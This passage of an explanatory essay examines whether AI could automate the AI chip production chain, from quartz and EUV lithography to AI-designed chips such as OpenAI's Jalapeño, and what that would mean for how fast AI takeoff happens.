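# Automated factories and AI-run research: could an AI developer build its own production chain, and how would that change takeoff?

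## What takeoff means and how AI hardware is made

In writing about the future of AI, *takeoff* means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The speed of takeoff is how long that takes. It could take months or decades, whether it starts soon or late, and forecasters have defended nearly everything in between.

A good part of their disagreement is about how much AI can do to improve AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: better algorithms, better chips and more chips. Algorithms are software, which a developer can work on in-house. Chips come out of a long production chain, which here means everything needed to make AI hardware, from mines and power plants through equipment makers and chip factories to data centres and robots. At several points, that chain depends on one or two companies.

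AI in late 2026 does research-level work in some fields and makes mistakes on easy tasks in others. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models questions that people find easy. The best five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, and nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were due to errors in visual perception.

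### Effective compute and doubling time

Computing power, or compute, is a count of arithmetic operations, either per second (for a chip) or in total (for training a model). *Effective compute* is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A developer that gets ten times as many chips and finds training methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. This measure combines hardware and algorithms into a single number by treating them as interchangeable, which is only roughly true. Forethought estimated that effective compute in training has recently doubled about every three months.

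*Doubling time* is how long a quantity takes to double. Something that grows at a continuous rate *g* per year multiplies by e^(*gt*) over *t* years, so it doubles when *t* = ln 2 / *g*, or about 0.69 / *g*. Growth figures for AI usually come as yearly multiples, and *g* is the natural logarithm of the multiple. In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.92, so the doubling time is 0.69 / 0.92 = 0.75 years, or nine months. Dividing 0.69 by 1.5 instead, because growth of 2.5 times is a rise of 150%, would wrongly give five and a half months. By comparison, an economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years.

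The nine-month figure measures the flow of new chips. *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) reports that the total stock of AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means it doubles about every seven months. The two figures also cover different periods, and sales growth has slowed since 2023, when sales grew about sixfold.

### The design

The rest of this section follows one chip, Nvidia's B300, from raw material to a working data centre. It belongs to the Blackwell generation, whose successor, Rubin, had only recently begun to ship as of autumn 2026.

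A chip starts as code in which engineers describe what the circuits should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns this description into a layout of billions of transistors, checks it for faults and produces the patterns that a factory will print. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, forecast that three firms would hold about three-quarters of the EDA market in 2025, with Cadence at 32%, Synopsys at 30% and Siemens at 13%. SEMI, an industry association, makes the same point and adds that an established tool is hard to dislodge. A leading-edge design usually takes two years or more from first plans to finished file, and large designers work on several generations at once.

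Nvidia designs chips and pays others to make them. Its products supply over 60% of AI computing power, by the count in *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months*, and Google and Amazon account for most of the remainder with chips designed for their own use; AMD and Huawei are the other sizeable names. Google's chips, called TPUs, reach it through the American firm Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that has become the customary unit for comparing AI hardware.)

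### The wafer

Silicon comes from quartz. Refiners purify it chemically and melt it in a crucible at over 1,400°C. They then dip a seed crystal into the melt and slowly pull it up while it turns, and the silicon solidifies onto the seed as a cylinder of near-perfect crystal. This takes days. Sawing and polishing turn the cylinder into wafers, thin discs usually 30 centimetres across. The largest wafer suppliers are the Japanese firms Shin-Etsu and Sumco.

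The crucible must also be made of quartz, and the quartz must be very pure because any impurity leaches into the melt at that temperature. Each crucible can be used only once. The American Ceramic Society estimates that roughly 70–90% of the world's crucible-grade quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a mining district in North Carolina. The consultancy CRU found that Sibelco and The Quartz Corp in the United States and Pacific Quartz in China shipped about 85% of all high-purity quartz in 2023. CRU also reported that producers were expanding, but that mines of comparable quality were scarce.

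### Lithography and the other tools

A *fab* is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers. Machines build up each chip in dozens of layers. For each layer, they coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, wash away part of the film, and etch or fill the exposed areas. The projection step, called lithography, determines how small the features can be, because light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which can print 38-nanometre features, according to ASML, the Dutch company that leads the field.

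*Extreme ultraviolet lithography*, or EUV, uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, more than 14 times shorter than the 193 nanometres used in deep ultraviolet lithography. No ordinary lamp gives off such light, so the machine has to make it from tin. As ASML describes the process, a generator shoots droplets of molten tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a pancake. A much stronger pulse then vaporises it into a plasma at around 500,000 K, which gives off the light. The cycle repeats 50,000 times a second. IEEE's *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* explains that all gases absorb this light strongly, so its whole path from source to wafer has to be in near-vacuum. Lenses would absorb it too, so the machines steer it with mirrors.

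As of October 2026, ASML was the only company selling these machines, according to *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (International Business Times, 2026). The Wikipedia article *Extreme ultraviolet lithography* cites a December 2025 Reuters report of a Chinese prototype, which is still some way from being a product. ASML itself mostly assembles parts made by other companies. It developed EUV with two German partners, the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker TRUMPF, and has 5,100 suppliers, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

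ASML shipped only 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and planned to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it sold 17 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. The company's announced expansion implies capacity for about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, and it expects demand to exceed supply in both years. An ASML spokesman told Think WIoT that building a machine takes months, but Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated that a brand-new customer would probably wait a couple of years for one (Jacobs, *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*, 2026).

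Lithography is the tightest bottleneck among the tools, but a fab also needs machines for deposition, etching and inspection. The leading suppliers of these are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan, with more overlap between suppliers than in lithography. Photoresist comes mainly from Japan. The unsigned *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026), from closelooknet, puts Japanese firms' share at over 90%, though this figure should be taken only as an indication of their dominance.

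### The fab

The B300's file goes to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, TSMC. Two figures for TSMC's position circulate, and they measure different things. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports TrendForce's estimate of its share of all contract chipmaking by revenue, old and simple chips included; The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) adds that Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%. For the advanced processes that AI chips need, Epoch AI puts TSMC at approximately 90%. There is some competition at the very front. Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest "2 nm" generation on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). (Such labels name a generation of manufacturing process. They do not measure anything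 on the chip.)

In its timing model, Epoch AI assumes that a fab makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. That lag applies to a fab that already exists, whereas Micron's new memory fab in Boise, begun in late 2022, should ship its first chips in mid-2027.

The AI chip designers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic output in 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment took much of the rest. An AI chip designer short of wafers that year could therefore outbid a phone maker, which is easier than waiting for a new fab. Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), expects this slack to shrink as newer AI chips such as Rubin move to the 3 nm process.

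### Memory and packaging

A logic die needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips right beside the logic die that feeds it data over a very wide connection. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports a Bernstein estimate, based on Korean export statistics, that Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter was $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's was $7.6 billion.

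High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about half of the four big AI chip designers' component costs at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, more than double the 141 in the earlier H200. All three HBM suppliers have effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the ASML machines.

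Packaging joins the logic dies to the memory stacks. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes TSMC as essentially controlling this packaging capacity. In the timing model, packaging happens about 8 weeks before the chip ships, and the memory must be on hand by then.

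Packaging was the tightest constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, though capacity has grown quickly. TSMC could package about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, according to industry estimates used by Epoch AI. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* reports a target of 140,000 by the end of 2026. Nvidia has reserved roughly half of 2026 output.

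### Servers, data centres and power

A finished B300 goes to a contract manufacturer, often a Taiwanese one such as Foxconn, Quanta or Wistron, which mounts it on a board with other processors and builds the boards into racks with networking, cooling and power supplies. Assembly takes weeks, much less time than chipmaking, and a buyer can switch assemblers far more easily than it can leave TSMC.

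The racks go into a data centre. Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, in Indiana, was the largest known AI site in mid-2026, with the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and a capital cost of $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is about $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Installation can be fast when the site and the chips are ready. Epoch AI records that Colossus 1, now owned by SpaceXAI, doubled from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025.

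Electricity takes longer to obtain. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a site that needs that much has to secure a grid connection or build its own power plant. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and buyers can wait years for one. More companies make transformers, but the waits for those are also long.

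### What AI developers buy and what they make

Cloud companies own most of the computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, and most of the chips are Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Anthropic is the listed user of Colossus 1, which belongs to a competitor.

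Such a developer makes its own software: the training methods, much of the data and the models. Google covers more of the chain than the others, since it also designs its own chips and owns data centres. It still depends on TSMC for wafers and packaging and on outside suppliers for memory. Meta, Microsoft and Tesla design AI chips too. None of these companies runs a leading-edge fab, although Tesla and SpaceX have announced one, the Terafab in Austin.

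## The argument in six premises

AI developers already use AI to write software, and some forecasters argue that AI could take over the production chain as well. It would design better chips and better machines for making them. Machines under its control would run the factories, which would produce more chips and more factory machines. The extra chips would make AI more capable, and the more capable AI would further improve the chips and factories. Hardware as well as software would then drive AI progress, and physical output could double in about a year or less instead of in decades.

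For this to happen, six things have to be true.

| Premise | What would count against it | Section that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI can do the research that improves chips and production equipment. | Progress keeps waiting for human specialists or slow physical experiments. | AI that designs chips and does hardware research |
| 2. AI-controlled machines can run the factories. | Plants still need people to repair, adjust and restart equipment. | Automating chip factories; Robots that make robots and components |
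| 3. The factories can together make or buy all they need. | An essential input comes from a supplier that cannot expand along with them. | Robots that make robots and components; How much of its own chain a developer would need |
| 4. Such a chain reproduces itself quickly. | A full set of factories needs many years to build a second set. | How fast a closed production chain could double |
| 5. No human task, scarce material or rule holds it to today's pace. | Output stays tied to something that robots cannot multiply. | Human tasks, materials and rules that could slow expansion |
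| 6. More and better hardware makes AI more capable. | Large increases in computing power bring little new ability. | What the production chain does to takeoff speed |

The word "buy" matters in premise 3 because a chip factory doesn't need its own quartz mine if it can buy quartz from a seller that expands as fast as the factory does. If the seller needs five years to double its output, its customers can't grow faster than that once they have used up its spare capacity.

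Premises 4 and 5 are both about speed. Premise 4 is about how long the machines would take to build a second set if everything they needed arrived on time, and premise 5 is about the inputs that might not arrive. For example, if machines take over nine-tenths of the human hours behind each chip but the last tenth still needs people, the same workforce can support at most ten times the output, however many robots there are.

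Premises 1 and 6 alone would let AI speed up its own progress, through better chips made in factories that people still run. Premises 2 to 5 would make physical output grow fast even if premise 6 were false, but the extra factories would not lead to smarter AI. The full argument needs all six. If each had an 80% chance of being true, and the chances were independent, the chance that all six were true would be only 26%. The premises are probably not independent, since an AI that could redesign an ASML machine would likely be good at designing robots too, so the combined chance would be higher. Most of the premises can also be true to different degrees, since a production chain could make 95% of its inputs or only half.

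None of the six premises is about who owns the factories. All six could hold in an industry with thousands of owners, so the section "Whether one developer could pull ahead" covers that question separately.

### Three feedback loops

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill described the three loops in March 2025 for Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. They classified the loops by which jobs AI would have to take over and how long the gains would take to produce better AI.

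In the *software loop*, AI does the work of an AI developer's research and engineering staff. It improves training methods, data and the techniques applied to a model after training. The main delay is training a new model, which takes an estimated three months. Improvements made after training take much less time.

In the *chip technology loop*, AI does all the research and design work at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The number of factories stays the same, but they make better chips. A developer can use these chips for larger training runs or to run more copies of the same model, which is like hiring more researchers. A fab can start printing a new design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference when millions are already in use. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill used the growth of Nvidia's revenue to estimate that it would take about 12 months to print as many chips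 as already existed. The total stock of AI computing power has more recently doubled every seven months, so the wait may now be shorter. A developer could also shorten it by giving the newest chips to its largest training runs.

In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots do all the labour of building and running chip factories, including mining and transporting raw materials. The extra chips they make lead to better AI, which designs better robots. The delay in this loop comes from building new factories, which takes years.

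The authors expect AI to take over these jobs in the same order, starting with software, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely virtual, and AI developers can record how their own staff do it and generate whatever training data they lack. Automating it also brings benefits soonest, so anyone in a hurry would start there. Research on chip technology is also mostly thinking, but it is more varied, and much of the skill passes from master to apprentice inside companies that are not AI developers. Checking an idea often requires a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it involves physical work of every kind across the whole supply chain, and robotics has progressed slowly.

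This order is an inference from where the data and incentives are, and no one has measured it. Delays also vary widely within each loop. A new Nvidia design can go straight into an existing fab, while an improvement to ASML's machines has no effect until someone builds and installs the new machines. Fitting out a fab with finished tools is much quicker than building the machines that make the machines that make the tools. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call their choice of three loops natural but somewhat arbitrary. They doubt that the slowest step in each loop will set the pace, because AI would improve through the fast steps first and then find ways to shorten the slow ones. That seems plausible for design work but is less clear for a fab waiting for a grid connection.

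They use the term *intelligence explosion* for very fast AI progress that AI itself drives, and they distinguish three kinds by the loops each needs. A software intelligence explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion also needs better chips, and a *full-stack intelligence explosion* needs all three loops. They expect the full-stack kind to be the least sudden, even though an additional loop can only add speed. If better software were enough for an explosion, the explosion would come before any new fab was ready, so having to wait for the fabs would mean that software had fallen short.

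Benjamin Todd, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, describes a hardware loop funded by revenue. Chips earn revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the additional computing power makes the models better and worth more. He estimates that the leading AI companies' computing power has grown by a factor of 3–4 a year and their revenue by a factor of 4–5. This loop is already running, but people do nearly all of the building, so the rapid growth in AI chips is not evidence for premise 2.

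### Intelligence explosion and industrial explosion

An intelligence explosion is growth in what AI can do. An *industrial explosion* is growth in physical output, and it starts when machines can build more machines without human labour. Either could happen without the other. Better software could make AI far more capable in existing data centres, and robot factories could build vast numbers of houses and solar panels without any improvement in AI. A full-stack intelligence explosion involves both, because it requires an industrial explosion at least in the industries that supply AI hardware.

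The growth comes from removing a limit on labour. Todd gives the standard economic reasoning that twice as many workers with twice as many tools and factories can make about twice as much. Today a company can reinvest its profits in machines, but it cannot manufacture workers. In a textbook model where machines contribute 40% of output and labour 60%, doubling the machines alone multiplies output by 2^0.4, or about 1.3. Doubling the robot workers as well doubles output, and the next doubling starts from that higher level.

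Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, argues that physical growth will start later than the intelligence explosion and go more slowly. One reason is the pace of technological improvement. The note puts the doubling time at about two years for AI chips' performance per dollar, a year or less for algorithmic efficiency, and perhaps one to four years for robots. Another reason is that a developer that has trained a capable model can run millions of copies at once, whereas making millions of humanoid robots would take years, even after the first perfect one was built.

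The note also describes a stage before robots can do everything, in which AI directs human workers. They might wear cameras and microphones and get advice in real time. Forethought guesses that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as people left office jobs that AI had taken over. Together, these changes would raise output roughly tenfold. The individual estimates are rough, since they rest mostly on differences in pay and productivity between today's workers and firms. But the stage matters for premise 2 because it means that output could rise a good deal while factories still depended on people. The limited supply of workers would eventually stop this growth. Further growth would require robot factories and later, in the note's most speculative stage, machines that build things at the atomic scale.

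### Automation without self-reproduction

Under ordinary automation, a car plant with 1,000 robots and no workers might make 100,000 cars a year, and ten years later it would still have the same number of robots and the same output. The owner would have saved a lot in wages and could spend it on a second plant, but the robots for that plant would have to come from a robot maker, which expands at its own pace. By contrast, a group of factories that makes all of its own machines and doubles every two years would be 32 times as large after ten years.

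The car plant is still a hard case because it makes no robots but could belong to such a group, and nobody could tell by looking at the plant alone. If it makes trucks that carry ore to the smelters that supply the robot factory, it is as much a part of the self-reproducing chain as the robot factory is. Forethought similarly says that a single robot probably won't be able to copy itself, and that reproduction takes a whole set of factories that make parts for each other's machines.

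The plant could also change what it makes. Todd notes that American car factories switched to military aircraft soon after the Second World War broke out. He estimates that the world's car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could instead make between 100 million and a billion human-sized robots a year. The estimate mainly covers manufacturing capacity at the car plants. The robots would also need motors, sensors and chips in quantities that today's suppliers may not be able to deliver.

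*Closure* is the share of its inputs that a production chain can make itself. A plant where robots assemble robots has low closure if it buys the motors, chips and batteries, even if no humans work there. It has automated only the last step of a long process, and it can grow only as fast as the firms that supply those parts.

### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a self-reproducing machine in the late 1940s. His lectures appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He observed that the machines studied until then all produced something unlike themselves. A computer, for example, takes in punched tape and produces more tape, not another computer. He imagined instead a machine that floats among spare parts, picks them up and assembles them.

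Von Neumann's design has three units and a description. A builder, A, reads the description of any machine and assembles that machine from parts. A copier, B, duplicates descriptions. A controller, C, has B copy the description, has A build the machine from one copy, then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it. If the description is of A + B + C, the result is another A + B + C with its own description. The design avoids an infinite regress because the machine uses the description once as instructions and once as text to copy without reading. Von Neumann then added a fourth item, D, which can be any machine. Given a description of A + B + C + D, the machine makes D as a by-product each time it copies itself. A production chain that makes AI chips while it expands would do the same on a much larger scale.

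Von Neumann also thought there was a critical size. Machine tools normally make things simpler than themselves, while living things have produced more complicated descendants. He concluded that machines with fewer than some number of parts, which he guessed was in the millions, could only make simpler machines, and that above that number the process of machines making machines could become "explosive". By this he meant growth in complexity more than in numbers.

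This shows that self-reproduction is logically possible for a machine. It supports premise 3 much less strongly, because von Neumann assumed an unlimited supply of ready-made parts and set aside energy. He admitted that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. He also warned that choosing parts that are too large defines the problem away, and that warning applies to a robot that assembles robots from finished motors and chips.

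Two successors tried to add back the supply of parts. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, describes the mathematician Edward Moore's 1956 proposal for "artificial living plants". These machines, which still do not exist, would take materials from air, water and soil, run on sunlight, copy themselves and yield something worth selling. Moore required them to multiply faster than money grows at compound interest, which at 5% means doubling in under 14 years. He thought the project might take five to ten years and $50–70 million if all went well, or several decades and hundreds of millions if it did not.

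In 1957, Konrad Zuse, a German computer pioneer, proposed a self-reproducing workshop with enough different machine tools to make all its own machines. He wanted to find the simplest workshop that could grow into a complete industrial plant. According to *From Idea to Reality*, Zuse also suggested that the workshop could make computers, and that these might evolve into an artificial intelligence better than people at invention. This is close to the modern argument, although he said almost nothing about how the workshop would be controlled.

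The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote mainly about machine intelligence and much less about factories. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed educating a machine, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He also imagined the main machines designing simple robots whose "brains" would be inside the main machines. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, which would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". His argument leaves out the step from a better design to a finished machine. That step now includes most of the production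 chain, though it may have looked like a detail in 1965.

Twenty years later, *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) put the hardware side into equations. Ray Solomonoff, an American machine learning researcher, started from the fact that the cost of computing was halving about every four years, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve in two years. The same spending would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computers cheaper still. Because spending stays constant, growth in the model comes from better hardware and not from a larger industry, so it has a chip technology loop but no chip production loop. The equations reach infinity within a finite time, which Solomonoff took as a sign that they break down before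 then. He also pointed out that the fall in cost had depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor and the integrated circuit, and that he had only faith that more would be discovered. The model includes no delay for building a factory.

### A developer's own statement

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, a blog post from June 2025, that "robots that can build other robots" were not that far off, and, in some sense, neither were data centres that can build other data centres. He imagined making the first million humanoid robots "the old-fashioned way". If those robots could then operate the entire supply chain, from digging up minerals and driving trucks to running factories, they could build more robots, which could build more chip factories and data centres. He concluded that the rate of progress would "obviously be quite different".

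The passage is conditional on premises 2 and 3. Altman gave no doubling time and did not explain why a million robots would be enough. He was more definite about the present, calling the use of AI tools in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he noted that this is not the same as an AI rewriting its own code without help. His company needs investors to pay for data centres, so he has an incentive to make future advances sound large and close. The post is better evidence of what the head of a leading developer considers possible than of what the robots will be able to do.

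Altman wrote that as the production of data centres becomes automatic, the cost of intelligence should fall to near the cost of electricity. This would require chips, buildings and cooling systems to become almost free. Anything still bought from a supplier that relied on human staff or a scarce material would add to the cost, so the prediction assumes a production chain with very high closure.

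## AI that designs chips and does hardware research

Premise 1 covers both designing chips and improving the equipment and recipes used to make them. A chip design is a computer file, and software can check most of it within hours or days. Improving equipment and recipes is slower, because researchers have to test changes on real silicon. AI has made much more progress on design. Fabs have already made chips with circuits that AI partly designed, but there is much less public evidence of AI progress on lithography machines and process recipes.

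### From a specification to a layout

Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) write in *Design Conductor* that a new leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds. All three work at Verkor, a startup that builds AI agents for chip design, so they benefit if conventional chip design looks expensive.

Engineers start with the architecture, deciding what units the chip will have, where its memory goes and how data will move. They then describe the circuits in a programming language for hardware, usually Verilog. This code is called RTL, for register-transfer level, because it specifies which values move between storage cells at each tick of the chip's clock. Next, engineers verify the code by simulating it on as many cases as possible to find mistakes. In physical layout, software converts the code into logic gates, places them on the silicon and routes the wires between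 them. If a signal can't get through its gates and wires within one tick, the engineers change the layout or go back and rewrite the code. When everything passes, they send the file to the fab, a step called *tape-out*.

Verification often takes more than half of a chip design budget. A software company can fix a bug with an update, but a chip designer may have to pay for new masks, the templates that carry the patterns. A set for the newest 2 nm process costs over $30 million.

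Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, went through all of these steps on its own in December 2025. Its 219-word instructions specified a simple processor using RISC-V, an open instruction set, with a clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The agent wrote a design proposal and reviewed it by tracing instructions through the processor tick by tick. It then wrote the code module by module, with a test for each. It checked the whole processor by running programs on both its design and Spike, an existing RISC-V simulator, and comparing the results. In one run, the processor put the third value in the wrong storage slot. The agent searched the signal records and traced the error to the processor executing instructions that a jump should have made it skip. After the design passed the tests, the agent ran open-source layout tools, read their timing reports and rewrote the circuits that were too slow.

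After twelve hours of this, the agent had a complete layout that ran at 1.48 GHz in simulation, a little short of the target. It scored about as well on the benchmark as an Intel Celeron from 2011. Without its caches, the processor covers 2,809 square micrometres, while Nvidia's H100 is about 290,000 times as large. No one has manufactured it, and no fab could print this layout, because the agent used ASAP7, an imitation 7 nm process that universities developed for teaching and research.

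Some engineers objected that open RISC-V designs are widely available online, so the underlying models had probably seen many of them in training. Verkor's team called this "a specious point", but their next experiment was a better answer. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), they gave a new version of the agent a task that, as far as they knew, had no published hardware to copy. The agent had to design a circuit to implement TurboQuant, a method Google had just announced for compressing the working memory that a language model uses while it writes.

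The agent took about 80 hours to choose the architecture, write and test the code, and produce a layout with 5,129 arithmetic units for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture. In TSMC's 16 nm process, the circuit would cover an estimated 5.7 square millimetres. During testing, the agent found that its shortcut for calculating exponentials was sometimes too inaccurate and replaced it with a better formula. The check on a complete language model covered only 64 tokens (word fragments) of context because the team was short of simulation servers. The team would have liked to test 32,000.

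Both versions still relied on people, mostly at the beginning and end. According to a passage from the first paper quoted in *An agent autonomously builds a 1.5 GHz Linux-capable RISC-V*, the agent sometimes built a much slower processor when its instructions left out a limit on clock cycles per instruction. An experienced engineer would probably have cared about this without being told. The second version could write its own specifications, but it sometimes proposed complicated rewrites when a small change to a layout script was enough. Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

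Other groups divide the work differently. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) describes a main agent that coordinates the project and a separate "hardening" agent that sets up and runs the layout software. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human suggested directions, such as having the processor execute several instructions at once, and approved the results. AI agents did the detailed design and checking. The agents carrying out the tasks ran 115 simulations of the code, 40 FPGA layouts and 4 tests on a physical board. Each kind of check is slower than the last, so it makes sense to run fewer of the later ones. This works because a circuit simulation is a very good guide to what the circuit will do, whereas no simulation is nearly as good for most materials and processes.

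### AI's work in manufactured chips

The oldest well-known case is AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described in *Nature* in 2021. It treats chip layout as a game in which it places large blocks, such as memory, one at a time and is then scored on wire length and how crowded the wires are. It adjusts its neural network to get better scores, and practice on earlier chips helps it with new ones. In Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence’s Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Goldie recalls that Google's chip engineers were "super skeptical" at first. She and Mirhoseini had taken their measure of wire length from academic papers.

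Google has used AlphaChip in several generations of its TPUs, so the layouts evidently work. Researchers disputed whether it beat other software. A group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method from Google's published code in 2023 and found that older techniques and a commercial tool often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the group had not pre-trained the method on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Few outsiders can settle the dispute, because the TPU layouts are secret. It matters less now, since newer systems work on the code that describes the chip as well as the layout.

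Nvidia also put AI-designed circuits into products early. The company reported in 2022 that its Hopper chips, including the H100, contained nearly 13,000 instances of them. A program called PrefixRL had found new ways to arrange the gates in adders and similar arithmetic circuits, and one of its adders was 25% smaller than a leading commercial tool's version at the same speed. Another Nvidia program redraws the company's library of standard cells, the small building blocks of logic, for each new manufacturing process. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2022 that this job had taken about ten people most of a year, and that the program could complete 92% of the cells in a few days. Each of these tools is useful for only one task, and Dally says in *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* that designing a whole GPU from a prompt is still a distant goal.

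In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go back to the model for further changes. Google gave it the Verilog code for a TPU arithmetic circuit that engineers had already optimised heavily. AlphaEvolve removed some unneeded bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still gave correct answers, and Google added the change to an upcoming chip. The practical benefit was small. According to DeepMind's paper, the standard software for turning code into gates had independently found the same saving.

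### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The most informative case so far is Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, because OpenAI used its own models in developing it and a fab has manufactured it. The chip is for inference, or running trained models. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that samples were running one of its models in the lab. OpenAI designed the architecture, Broadcom did much of the physical design, and TSMC makes the chip on its 3 nm process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

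OpenAI's engineers used models at most stages of the project. They wrote parts of the design in XLS, an open-source tool that lets engineers describe hardware in code closer to ordinary programming and converts the result to Verilog (Infobae, *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño*, 2026). This suited language models, which had been trained on much more ordinary code than Verilog. By the end, OpenAI's internal models could work on Verilog directly and were close to operating some of the design tools by themselves.

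OpenAI reports that the models' changes reduced the area of logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit, which does the multiplications that dominate AI work. It also reports that one redesigned multiplier was about 15% smaller and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The changes worked in the manufactured chip. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in October 2025 that human experts agreed with the models' improvements but would have needed about a month to find them, according to Exame's *IA da OpenAI encurta semanas de trabalho humano para horas*.

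Hardwareluxx's *KI optimiert KI-Chips* points out that these percentages apply to individual blocks, not the whole chip. If the matrix unit took up 30% of a chip, a 10% saving there would free 3% of the total. That would help when wafers are scarce, but it is much less than a new generation of hardware would bring.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as Nvidia's Blackwell systems on three models, based on each chip's official power rating. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip it had been able to test on several open models. It attributed this to designing the hardware and software together. Jalapeño's performance is therefore poor evidence of how much AI contributed, since a human team with the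 same plan might have built something nearly as good, though later.

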